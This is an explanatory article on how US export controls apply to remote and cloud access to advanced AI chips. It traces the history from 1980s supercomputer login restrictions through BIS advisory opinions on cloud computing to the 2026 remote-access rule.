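# US Export Controls and Remote Access to AI Chips Through the Cloud

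## How export controls work, and why renting a chip is different from buying one

United States export controls are federal rules on which goods, software and technical information may go abroad, to whom, and for what purpose. Many cover products with both civilian and military uses, which since October 2022 have included the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone who wants to ship an advanced AI chip to China needs a license from the Department of Commerce. For several years, however, a Chinese company could generally use the same chip by remote access, meaning over a network from another location, without anyone needing a license.

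The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge, narrowed the gap on November 19, 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, meaning it takes effect before the public has had a chance to comment. Even under the new rule, the license applies to the chip, and computing time as such is still not an export.

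When BIS (2023) revised its chip controls, it explained that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance tools. If that is the concern, it matters little whether the chip is in Beijing or in a Malaysian data center with a fast connection to Beijing. Legal restrictions, however, have depended heavily on the chip's location.

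### The agency, the statute and the regulations

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The statute lets the government control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, along with certain activities of US persons, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS uses the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to specify which transactions need a license.

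The regulations need not go as far as the statute allows. In the part of the EAR called *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, BIS says that it is describing how far it has exercised its legal authority, and that the statutes set the limits of that authority. Much of the later argument about cloud computing depends on this distinction, because BIS can fill a gap in its own regulations without Congress, but not a gap in the statute. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let BIS license remote access itself, places the gap in current law. In a statement quoted by Latham & Watkins, he said that BIS has "no authority to require a license" when foreign actors train AI models on chips under US jurisdiction.

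BIS mainly regulates "items". Its *Definitions of Terms* defines these as commodities, software and technology, and a commodity as any article, material or supply other than software or technology. A chip is a commodity, but an hour of computing on it is not a commodity, software or technology.

An item is "subject to the EAR", and so under BIS's jurisdiction, if it is in the United States or if it is of US origin, wherever it is now. Foreign-made goods are also subject to the EAR if they contain enough controlled US content (more than 25 percent by value for most destinations) or if they were made with specified US technology, software or equipment. The rest of the regulations apply to any item that is subject to the EAR, but many of these items do not need a license.

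### What counts as an export

Suppose a company headquartered in Beijing wants to use 1,000 H100s, a data center chip from the American firm Nvidia. The chips might reach the company in several ways, and BIS has a term for each.

An export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A seller in California who sends chips to Beijing is exporting them to China, even if the crates pass through Malaysia, because BIS goes by the final destination.

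A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A Malaysian distributor that sends 1,000 H100s it already owns to Beijing is making a reexport and needs a license, just as the Californian seller would, even though no American takes part in the deal.

An in-country transfer is a change in an item's end user or end use within one foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. If a Malaysian firm sells its servers to the Beijing company's local subsidiary and leaves them in the same racks, that is an in-country transfer because the end user has changed.

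A deemed export occurs when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an engineer in California who shows controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office has exported them to China. The rule does not cover remote use of a chip, because it applies only to technology and source code, and "release" means letting a foreign person see or hear them, by inspection or by oral or written exchange. Running a program on an H100 does not teach the user how to make one. BIS has also excluded deemed exports from the main license requirement for advanced chips.

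The definition of an export goes beyond shipment and disclosure for spacecraft, but not for computers or any other hardware. BIS also counts the transfer of a spacecraft's registration, control or ownership to certain foreign persons as an export, presumably because a satellite already in orbit cannot be shipped across a border. A person in the United States who hands control of a satellite to a Chinese operator therefore makes an export, even though the satellite stays in the same orbit.

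### How a license requirement comes about

An exporter first looks up the item on the Commerce Control List, where BIS gives each entry a code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment; 4A090 is the corresponding entry for computers that contain such chips. Some other products that contain these chips, including certain servers, are listed under other entries, in paragraphs ending in ".z". Together these make up the advanced computing items. BIS confirmed in *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that a control on the chips extends to the products that contain them, so selling a chip already mounted in a server does not avoid the control.

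Whether a chip needs a license also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and the most important here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. As the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), China includes Hong Kong for this purpose; Macau is not in the group, and BIS names it separately in each rule. In October 2023 BIS extended the license requirement for advanced chips to countries in D:5, D:1 (national security concern) and D:4 (missile concern), exempting those that also appear on its lists of closer partners. The requirement did not cover Singapore or Malaysia.

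An export can require a license because of who will use the item, even if the destination alone would not require one. BIS publishes an Entity List of organizations that need a license to receive items that others in the same country can receive without one. For advanced chips, BIS also considers where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where the company operates.

Finally, whether an export needs a license can depend on its end use. A chip too weak for 3A090 may still need a license if the exporter knows that it will go into a supercomputer in China. Such end-use controls are why "knowledge" is so important in the EAR. A shipment of H100s to Beijing needs a license whatever the exporter believes, but an end-use control generally applies only to someone who knows of the forbidden use. BIS defines knowledge broadly, to include awareness of a high probability that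 something is so. It will infer that awareness from conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts, as when a seller has good reason to suspect where the chips are going and deliberately doesn't ask.

If a sale requires a license, the exporter applies to BIS unless the sale qualifies for a License Exception, a standing authorization to export without one. BIS reviews each application under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. A change in that policy can matter as much as a change in the list, because a license requirement is in practice a ban if BIS will almost certainly refuse the license.

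### Measuring a chip

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). The formula is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip is working with. A chip can usually handle several sizes, and the highest product counts. (In the technical notes to 3A090 the formula has an extra factor of two, because BIS there counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single step. Manufacturers already count them as two operations, so their figures can go straight into the version above.)

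Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers for the SXM version of the H100, the more powerful of two, and marks the figure with an asterisk. According to the footnote in the copy of the datasheet at Manuals.plus, *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*, the figure assumes sparsity, and the rate without it is half as high. Sparsity is a shortcut that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. TPP doesn't count it, so the figures marked with an asterisk must be halved before TPP is calculated.

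| Type of number | Datasheet figure (trillions per second) | Without sparsity | Bit length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point (tensor core) | 67 | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| 32-bit floating point | 67 | 67 | 32 | 2,144 |
| 16-bit floating point (tensor core) | 1,979 | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit floating point or integer (tensor core) | 3,958 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The H100 therefore has a TPP of roughly 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which a chip falls under paragraph .a of 3A090 on processing power alone. The last two rows give the same result because the chip does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long, and multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing under the rule by designing for shorter numbers. The aggregate TPP of a group of chips is the sum of their individual TPPs, which is about 15.8 million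 for the Beijing company's 1,000 H100s.

### What a cloud customer receives

A cloud operator, meaning a company that owns or runs a data center and sells computing on it, buys the servers, installs them, and pays for the power and cooling. A customer opens an account and reserves machines for a period of time. The customer then sends its programs and data over the network, the machines run the programs, and the results come back the same way. For an AI developer, the data might be a large body of text and the result a trained model, which is a file of numbers that the developer can copy to its own computers and keep.

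The customer never possesses the chips, so it cannot resell them or take them apart, and it loses access to the computing power when the contract ends or the operator cuts off its account. In these respects, a Chinese company gets much less from renting than from buying. But if it has used the chips to train a model, it keeps the model, which was BIS's original concern.

Some of what crosses the network may itself be subject to the EAR. A customer that creates controlled technical data on a rented machine and downloads it abroad could be making an export. The customer is the exporter in that case; BIS advised in 2009 that the provider of the computing capacity is not. In January 2025, BIS added the weights of certain advanced trained models (the numbers that make up the model) to the Commerce Control List as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the rule, and it removed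 the entry for model weights in November 2026.

### Beijing, Singapore, Malaysia

The Beijing company first orders its 1,000 H100s for delivery in Beijing. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced BIS's chip controls in October 2022, and this order has needed a license since then. It is enough that the chip is on the list and the destination is in D:5. The chance of getting a license changed in January 2026, when BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers Nvidia's H200 and less capable chips. The H100 should qualify, since Lockwood describes the H200 as the same processor with more and faster memory. According to BIS's (2026) summary of the rule, the exporter must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply and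 that the recipient has adequate security, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.

So the company has its Singapore subsidiary place the order instead. This would have worked during the first year of the controls, because BIS had not yet adopted the headquarters test. Since November 17, 2023, the order has needed a license because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing.

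That is BIS's position, but for a year exporters had some reason to doubt it. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from its own provision into a new worldwide requirement, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. According to Scott Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, the trade was unsure whether the older test still applied. On May 31, 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the test had remained in force throughout, though bona fide data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. Tom's Hardware, in *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China*, described the same document as ending a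 lawful route. It also cited a South China Morning Post report in which one source put the number of servers bought through foreign subsidiaries in the hundreds of thousands, but a single unnamed source is weak evidence for that figure. BIS and Tom's Hardware cannot both be right about whether the route was lawful before the guidance, and sellers who relied on it being lawful had no written assurance from BIS.

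Finally, the Beijing company tries renting. A Malaysian cloud operator with no Chinese parent buys 1,000 H100s, installs them near Kuala Lumpur, and sells the company time on all of them, giving it the computing it had sought from the start. Before November 2026, the operator could generally buy the chips without a license. In June 2026 the government's online edition of the regulations, the eCFR, still showed a license requirement for "any destination worldwide" under *Regional stability*, but this came from the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS had said it would not enforce that requirement for buyers without a parent in D:5 or Macau. The rental generally did not need a license either. The chips stayed where they were, so there was no export or reexport, and the operator still owned and ran them, so on the usual understanding there was no new end user.

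The usual understanding could be challenged. BIS's headquarters test covers chips "for" a company with its headquarters in China, and one could argue that a data center with a single tenant in Beijing is "for" that tenant, whoever owns the building. BIS made several assertions in the November 2026 rule about the legal status of earlier arrangements like this one, and Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "significant but contestable". The rule leaves less room for argument about new arrangements. The 1,000 chips exceed 12 million in aggregate TPP, the threshold for the rule's end-use control, so an exporter that knows they will serve the Beijing company now needs a license before sending them to Malaysia.

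## 1980s to 2006: Supercomputer exports came with limits on who could log in

In the 1980s, American officials faced a problem similar to the Malaysian rental, but with supercomputers and customers who were more likely to be Soviet than Chinese. They concluded that refusing to sell a machine achieves little if the buyer can use one elsewhere. For about two decades, the government therefore limited who could log in to the most powerful computers that American companies exported.

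In 1985, the world had fewer than 150 supercomputers, each costing more than $10 million, as Sanger reported in *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers* (1985). Because supercomputers were useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes, the United States banned their sale to the Soviet bloc and the other countries proscribed by CoCom, a committee in which Western governments coordinated export controls during the Cold War.

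### A no-access clause in every sale

In March 1984 a US interagency group decided to seek an agreement with Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers. The State Department's declassified *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) records that officials thought it futile to keep the machines out of communist countries if citizens of those countries could study them, or even run military programs on them, elsewhere. Japan agreed that foreign sales would carry a clause denying access to nationals of the proscribed countries, which then included China. West Germany also took part, and the State Department treated the arrangement as classified.

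The department listed three aims for its supercomputer controls. Two concerned the machines and the technology for making them. The third was to stop nationals of proscribed countries from using Western supercomputers for military or intelligence work that they could not do on less powerful machines. BIS has much the same concern about AI chips today.

*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) reports that a working group led by the U.S. Commerce Department settled the terms of each sale with the manufacturer under informal guidelines. American manufacturers complained that Japan enforced its side more loosely and so won sales that they had to refuse. At home, however, Japan was stricter than the United States. By August 1985, it had rejected about three dozen visa applications to keep people away from its supercomputers.

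### The August 1985 meeting

The United States had no such rule at home. By the State Department's account, scientists from proscribed countries had spent hundreds of hours on American supercomputers. When American negotiators had to explain this, they said the matter was under review. On August 12, 1985, William Schneider, an under secretary of state, called the agencies together to agree on "domestic safeguards" that would match what the United States was asking of other countries.

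Not counting the Defense Department's own machines, the United States had 65 American-made supercomputers. Government agencies had 29, universities six and private companies 30. Most of the companies kept their machines for themselves, but two of the machines were open to any customer who paid for time. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, was about to pay for four more supercomputer centers at universities.

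Nearly every agency at the meeting wanted a strict ban on nationals of proscribed countries using the government's own supercomputers. The exceptions were the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the White House science office. Both said nobody had briefed them on the threat and the case for a ban was not well developed. They asked to wait until they had visited the Los Alamos laboratory, and Schneider agreed.

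For university and private machines, the agencies had three options. The government could ban access outright and enforce the ban through visas. It could impose the same ban but grant exceptions case by case. Or it could allow "indirect access", with the managers of each computer center screening and monitoring what these users ran. The working group's options paper described problems with all three. Visa restrictions would be hardest to enforce at commercial time-sharing services, which knew less about their customers than universities did. Indirect access would let harmless science continue, but center managers would have to deal with users logging in remotely, and the United States could hardly keep insisting on a full ban abroad.

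The Defense Department argued publicly for the ban. Stephen Bryen, who was in charge of its trade security policy, told Sanger (1985), in *Curb on Campus Computers*, that if the government refused to sell the computers but gave access to them on American soil, "you have lost the whole export-control battle in one swoop". Officials were more afraid that Soviet visitors would use the machines to solve problems in aerodynamics, nuclear weaponry and code-breaking than that they would steal the technology, according to the article.

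The NSF had already tried to ban citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China from using the machines at its new centers. It wrote the ban into the centers' contracts, but the universities refused to sign, as Physics Today reported in September 1985 in *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses*. The NSF then asked the centers only to follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. San Diego and the consortium at Princeton agreed. Illinois and Cornell still objected, and the NSF dropped the requirement for them.

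University officials objected that the centers would do no classified work and that a university should not have to police its students and visitors. They also doubted the threat, telling Sanger that Soviet scientists would hardly reveal a secret military project by running it on an American campus, and could not get enough computer time for a serious one. The American Physical Society called the proposed restrictions an "unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom" in a statement printed with Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* that December. An NSF official, John Connolly, ran the names of 700 lead researchers through State Department computers and found two, both Czech, whom the policy might exclude. That suggests the problem was small, though a check of lead researchers would miss the students and visitors working under them.

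The agencies settled little at the meeting. They agreed to treat the NSF's centers like private machines and to send a team to consult the universities. The team would open by proposing a ban. The agencies also accepted a set of voluntary security guidelines, except one on remote terminals. The working group had proposed physically securing every terminal that could connect to a supercomputer. The NSF replied that there were too many terminals and that it would be better to secure the front-end computers through which users connected. The agencies sent the question back to the working group.

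In late September the NSF's director, Erich Bloch, offered Schneider an alternative to a ban. The centers would lock up the machines, require passwords, measure each user's time to the millisecond, and make lists of users available to the intelligence agencies. Bloch conceded that authorized users who abused their access were a bigger concern than intruders, but thought the centers would notice the abuse. Physics Today reported in December that the agencies were still weighing his proposal against visa restrictions. By then the State Department also wanted any policy to cover commercial machines, because a ban that applied only to campuses would leave foreign users free to buy time from a company such as Boeing.

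### A number for a supercomputer

Controls abroad became more formal after Japan and the United States concluded a new round of consultations on June 6, 1991 (White House, 1991). The two governments defined a supercomputer as any computer above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure that served the same purpose as TPP does for AI chips. They simplified sales to many friendly countries. For countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, they would require strict safeguards against misuse and consult each other before every export.

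By 1993, Johnston recounts, ordinary engineering workstations were reaching the 195 MTOPS limit, and their manufacturers were lobbying hard for relief. The Clinton administration raised the American definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS that year. Japan protested and raised its own definition only to 1,500, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a 2006 report for Congress by McLoughlin and Fergusson.

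In January 1996 the Commerce Department sorted countries into four tiers:

- Tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, could receive computers of any power without a license.
- Tier 2, which included South America and much of Southeast Asia, had a threshold of 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, had two thresholds. Military and weapons-related buyers needed a license above 2,000 MTOPS, and all others above 7,000.
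- Tier 4 consisted of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. Sales there needed a license, which the government presumed it would deny.

### What the buyer signed

A buyer in a Tier 3 country whose computer needed a license also had to sign a security safeguard plan, which set physical, staffing and computer-access conditions. BIS published the standard text as *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, in a version that dates from 2006 or later. The signer was the "ultimate consignee", normally the organization that would keep the machine. For most commercial buyers that signature was enough. *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, also from BIS, says that military users and universities in Tier 3 would most likely also need their own government to certify the plan. The certified plan then went to BIS through the US embassy, and the exporter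 was never allowed to handle it.

The buyer promised to use the computer only for activities BIS had approved, and never for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. It could not resell the machine, transfer it within the country or make it more powerful without BIS's permission. It also had to keep the machine in a secure building.

The plan also covered the daily running of the computer. Its software had to admit only authorized users, detect attempts to break in, limit how much each person could use, and keep usage logs. Security staff had to arrange monitoring around the clock, decide whether each user was acceptable, issue passwords, and change them at unpredictable intervals. They had to inspect programs where necessary and remove any that broke the terms of the license. They had to keep the usage logs for at least two years, and the buyer had to report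 any security breach to the exporter immediately. US officials could inspect the site at short notice, review the logs, analyze the programs, and check who the users were.

A separate clause barred anyone from having "remote computational access" without BIS authorization. BIS defined computational access as the ability to create, load or execute a program. This excluded people who only retrieved stored data or entered transactions into an approved program, such as a bank clerk sending payments to a central computer. The definition covered an engineer uploading a simulation from another city, and it would also cover a cloud customer who trains an AI model on rented chips, since training means loading and running one's own program. It probably would not cover someone who types questions into a finished chatbot.

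Every license application also had to state whether the computer would have remote users, where they would be, and whether their computational access would be full or limited. If remote users had full access and were not restricted to a particular application, BIS could require an addendum to the plan for each remote site, usually signed by someone responsible for that site. A large corporation whose offices ran only business or financial software needed one plan for the whole company. Universities, research institutions and military users received closer scrutiny than other buyers, especially when they wanted full remote access.

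The government did much less checking than the plan allowed. A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox examined the issue as part of a wider investigation of technology transfers to China. *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of its report (Cox Committee, 1999), cites a September 1998 review by Congress's audit office. Commerce officials told the auditors that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did, that they had made no short-notice visits, and that they monitored no machine remotely. They considered compliance the exporter's responsibility. Officials who did visit a site could usually confirm only that the computer was still there. Even these visits were rare in China, because the Chinese government resisted them until June 1998. By that November, Commerce had completed one under a new agreement.

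### Limits by nationality

Most exported computers did not need an individual license, and so came without a safeguard plan. They shipped under License Exception CTP, named after "composite theoretical performance", the quantity that MTOPS measured. In *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, barred nationals of the seven Tier 4 countries from accessing computers exported under this exception "either physically or computationally". But commercial buyers only had to deny such nationals "user-accessible programmability", roughly the ability to put in or change programs. So an Iranian engineer at a company in Germany could use an application on the company's American supercomputer, but could not write new programs for it.

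China was not among the seven. The secret clause of 1984 had covered Chinese nationals, but the government had since removed them from the list of people a buyer had to keep off the machine. A Chinese buyer whose computer came with a safeguard plan still needed BIS's permission for remote access, but the exception itself did not limit Chinese users anywhere.

In 2006, BIS changed its measure of computing power and replaced License Exception CTP with License Exception APP ("adjusted peak performance"). The new exception kept a nationality limit on physical and computational access, which BIS had to interpret for cloud providers in 2009.

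### The weapons laboratories

The Cox Committee also found that foreign nationals were using computers that had not been exported, including some of the most powerful in the United States, which were at the nuclear weapons laboratories. One of the machines they used was modest by the Energy Department's standards but well above the export control threshold. The laboratories had never obtained a license for such use, and Commerce officials could not remember any applications. The laboratories did not measure their computers in MTOPS. Five universities also gave hundreds of students and staff, up to half of them foreign nationals, access to the machines that the laboratories used for weapons research.

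The committee thought that a Chinese visitor to an American laboratory should get no more computing power than China could buy, which was essentially Bryen's argument of 1985. It went further on the law, taking the view that foreign nationals who used these computers were generally receiving deemed exports, as were Chinese nationals and organizations that logged in over the internet.

If that was right, the government already had the power to require licenses for remote access. But the deemed export rule covers only releases of technology or source code, and the committee did not explain how computing time alone could count as a release. Some visitors to the laboratories may have seen controlled technology during their work, and their hosts would then have needed licenses. Commerce had never received a license application. The committee's explanation was that the laboratories did not understand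 the rule, but the lack of applications is equally consistent with most of this use needing no license.

### Why the rules came to cover so few machines

The safeguards worked best when supercomputers were huge machines that came from a handful of manufacturers and needed their continuing support. By the early 1990s, manufacturers were building very fast computers out of ordinary microprocessors. In *High-Performance Computing*, Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) observed that these chips sold in quantities of 100,000 or more, were widely available outside the CoCom countries, and were small enough to fit tens or hundreds in a suitcase. They cautioned that a pile of chips did not make a supercomputer, because the software to run them together was hard to write. This became less of an obstacle as clusters, groups of linked ordinary computers, spread through the commercial market.

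The login rules were hard to apply to clusters. A buyer could import many computers that each fell below the threshold and link them into a machine that would have needed a license if exported whole. An exporter who knew of such a plan could not use License Exception CTP for it, but one who did not know could ship the computers without a safeguard plan or a list of remote users.

The government responded by raising the threshold. McLoughlin and Fergusson record the changes for civilian buyers in Tier 3:

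| Announced | License required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (up from 20,000) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last figure is nearly a thousand times the 1991 threshold for a supercomputer. It matched the performance of a popular type of server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By 2004 a new desktop computer typically ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the level that had once required consultations between the US and Japanese governments.

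Industry groups argued that controls on such common products only sent customers to foreign competitors. Critics in Congress and elsewhere replied that successive administrations had raised the threshold without knowing what buyers did with the machines. That complaint had some merit. American companies exported 23 computers of between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to China without a license in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and planned to export another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Arzamas-16 obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license requirement. Congress responded in November 1997 by requiring advance notice of many sales to Tier 3 countries and checks after delivery, but the thresholds kept rising.

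The safeguard plan requirement has lasted longer than most of these rules. In April 2006 BIS moved it to *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* of the EAR, which lists special requirements for license applications, and it was still there in August 2026. Anyone who applies for a license to send a high-performance computer to Tier 3, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, or parts to upgrade one already there, must include a plan signed by the end user. The paragraph in the supplement does not mention remote users. BIS put the ban on unauthorized remote access in its sample plan, and the duty to name remote users in its guidance to applicants.

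### How far the precedent goes

Supporters of controls on cloud computing can fairly say that the United States has regulated remote use before. BIS decided that it could ask who would log in, from where and with what privileges, and that it could require a foreign buyer to keep logs and admit inspectors. It has asked for similar things in some AI chip licenses since 2024.

In all these cases, though, BIS was setting conditions on the export of a machine. Buyers accepted the conditions to get the computer, and if no computer crossed a border, BIS had no export to attach them to. Officials in 1985 seem to have recognized this problem. For computers inside the United States, they considered visas, a system of exceptions, monitoring by the centers and voluntary guidelines, but none of their three options treated computing time as an export. The Cox Committee came close to doing so, but it relied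 on a doubtful reading of the deemed export rule.

The Beijing company's last plan, to rent from a Malaysian operator, would have been even easier to carry out in 2001 than in the years before November 2026. By 2001, Malaysia, Singapore and Hong Kong were in Tier 1, so an American manufacturer could have sent the operator a supercomputer of any power under License Exception CTP. The operator would have had to keep nationals of seven countries from programming it, but China was not one of them. As long as the work had nothing to do with weapons, the operator could have sold as much computing time as the company wanted.

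## 2009 to 2018: Commerce decides that computing services are not exports

The supercomputer rules assumed that the owner of a machine could tell who was using it. By 2008, companies were selling computing from large pools of linked machines, and software sent each customer's work to whichever machines were free. One of these companies asked BIS in October 2008 how export controls applied to its business. BIS answered on January 13, 2009 with a four-page advisory opinion, a letter that interprets the EAR for one set of facts. BIS's main conclusion was that selling computing capacity is not an export, and it still held that position when it began to control AI chips in 2022.

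### Five questions from a cloud provider

The company, which BIS has not publicly named, sold capacity for storing data and running programs on customers' data. It told BIS that customers needed no special expertise, that any software they had to download was generally open source, and that it could not see what they were running.

Its most basic question was whether the EAR covered the service if it sent customers no controlled software or technology. BIS (2009) replied that the service was not subject to the EAR because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". This follows from the definition of an item, which does not include computing time. BIS added that a provider can still become an exporter by sending software that is subject to the EAR along with the service, or by sending unpublished manuals or advice on how to use the system.

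The company also asked about the US-person controls, which restrict what Americans do even when no controlled item moves. BIS said that these applied. A US person needed a license to perform a service if they knew, in the EAR's broad sense, that it would directly assist missile work in a country of missile concern, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. This provider had said that it could not see what its customers ran. The export lawyer DeButts (2014) later told clients that a provider does not have to police its servers but is answerable for what it knows.

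The company asked whether it would be the exporter if a customer used the service to produce controlled technical data and then sent the data abroad. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States who has the authority, as a "principal party in interest", to send an item out of the country. A principal party in interest is someone who receives the primary benefit of the transaction. BIS reasoned that the customer receives the benefit of exporting the data, so the provider is not the exporter unless it is acting as a foreign customer's agent.

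BIS also noted that a customer abroad cannot be the exporter, because the definition requires the exporter to be in the United States. Lawyers often say this answer makes the customer the exporter, but that is true only for a customer in the United States. When a customer abroad downloads its own results, there is a principal party in interest but no exporter under BIS's reasoning.

The next answer concerned computers exported under License Exception APP, whose nationality limit then covered Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria. The company argued that its software assigned machines so fluidly that nobody could tell whether a particular customer was using one of those computers. BIS began with the general principle that the limits bind a cloud provider that receives a computer under APP, or under a license with similar conditions, even though the service it sells is not subject to the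 EAR.

BIS then accepted the company's argument as an exception. The limits do not apply where customers may be using several systems at once and nobody can tell which, because applying them there would also affect machines never exported under APP. BIS could have told providers to keep APP machines out of shared pools but did not, so a provider could in effect avoid the limits by putting the machines into a large enough pool. The general principle has proved more important than the exception, because it lets BIS regulate a cloud through its hardware. The conditions on remote users in some AI chip licenses since 2024 work the same way.

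Finally, BIS told the company that it did not have to ask customers their nationality, since the service was not subject to the EAR. A provider that knew a customer was involved in missile work still had to consider whether the customer was in a country of missile concern, but the rule did not cover citizens of such a country who lived elsewhere. BIS also reminded the company that the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers economic sanctions, might separately require a license to serve certain countries or people.

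### Foreign administrators and the missing exporter

Another American provider then asked whether it needed deemed export licenses for its foreign IT administrators, who might see customers' controlled technology while maintaining its systems. BIS answered on January 11, 2011. According to Gatti and Rothberg's *US Export Controls & Cloud Computing* (2012), BIS assumed that the customers' data might include controlled technology and that the provider looked at it only when required by law, with a customer's consent, or through automatic tools such as spam filters.

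BIS said that the provider did not need the licenses. It reasoned that a company that provides computing capacity is not an exporter, and so would not be making a deemed export if a foreign administrator monitored customers' data. BIS limited its answer to these facts and warned that other releases of technology to foreign employees might require a license.

The lawyer Clif Burns pointed out the flaw within a month, in *Once More Unto the Breach* (Export Law Blog, 2011). Someone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter even if they are not an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the rule uses the word "deemed". Burns was right, because the rule exists to cover people who send nothing abroad, so a provider cannot escape it just by showing that it sends nothing abroad. BIS might have argued instead that the provider had not released anything,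 because the customer had put the technology where the administrator could see it, but that would have made the customer responsible.

John Villasenor, an electrical engineer at UCLA, reached the same result by elimination in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* (2011). If controlled technology has passed to a foreign administrator, a deemed export may well have occurred, and the only parties involved were the provider, the administrator and the customer. BIS had excluded the provider, and the administrator can hardly have exported to himself. That leaves the customer, who could in theory have asked about the nationality of every administrator, but whose contract generally did not mention it.

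Other lawyers read the two opinions the same way. The law firm Nixon Peabody warned clients in August 2011 that no contract with a provider would shift responsibility away from the customer. Braverman and Wong (2013), in *Cloud Computing*, added that the government essentially applies strict liability when enforcing these rules, so a customer's ignorance might reduce the penalty but would generally not be a defense.

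### Software that stays on the server

In September 2014 someone asked BIS about "cloud-based storefronts", where customers run an application on the seller's server instead of downloading it. Most people would now call this software as a service. Foreign governments outside a list of favored countries could not freely receive certain encryption software, and the question was whether those governments could use it online without a license.

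BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that foreign users could use software on a US server without an export license for the software. The user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, but the software stays where it is, so it is not exported. BIS acknowledged that some technology might be exported in the process. It applied the same reasoning to servers abroad. A company could export the software under a license exception to a private operator in almost any country, and foreign governments' use of it on that operator's server would not be a reexport.

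This is the same situation as the Malaysian rental, with software in place of chips. In both cases, a user who is not allowed to have an item gets its full benefit over the network from an operator who is. BIS had considered and approved this arrangement eight years before it controlled AI chips.

In Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*, Burns called this a "literalist" view of software exports, because the foreign user can use the program exactly as if they had downloaded it. He thought cloud companies would welcome the opinion, but that it could mislead them because BIS had not repeated its 2009 reminder about sanctions. An American company that let a user in Iran run its software would still be exporting a service in violation of OFAC's rules, even if BIS did not consider the software exported. Latham & Watkins credits the opinion with allowing the software-as-a-service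 industry to grow rapidly, since companies did not have to treat each customer's session as a possible export.

### The encryption carve-out of 2016

All three opinions concerned the obligations of providers. Customers who stored controlled data in the cloud had a different problem, because sending technical data to a server abroad is an export even if nobody there reads it. Villasenor gave the example of an American provider that opens a data center in Europe and shifts work there during busy hours in the United States. Its American customers might then break the law every day without knowing it.

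They could not solve this by applying for licenses. Schoorl (2012) explained in *Clicking the "Export" Button* that an applicant has to name the destination, and usually neither the customer nor the provider knew when or where data would move. Violations could bring civil fines of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Many lawyers advised clients to keep controlled technology out of the cloud. Schoorl proposed a license exception for American companies that stored data abroad for use at home.

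BIS went further in June 2016. Under a new section of the EAR, § 734.18, sending or storing technology or software in encrypted form is not an export at all if it meets four conditions, which Latham & Watkins set out:

- The material is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it.
- The encryption meets a specified federal standard or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores it in a Country Group D:5 country.

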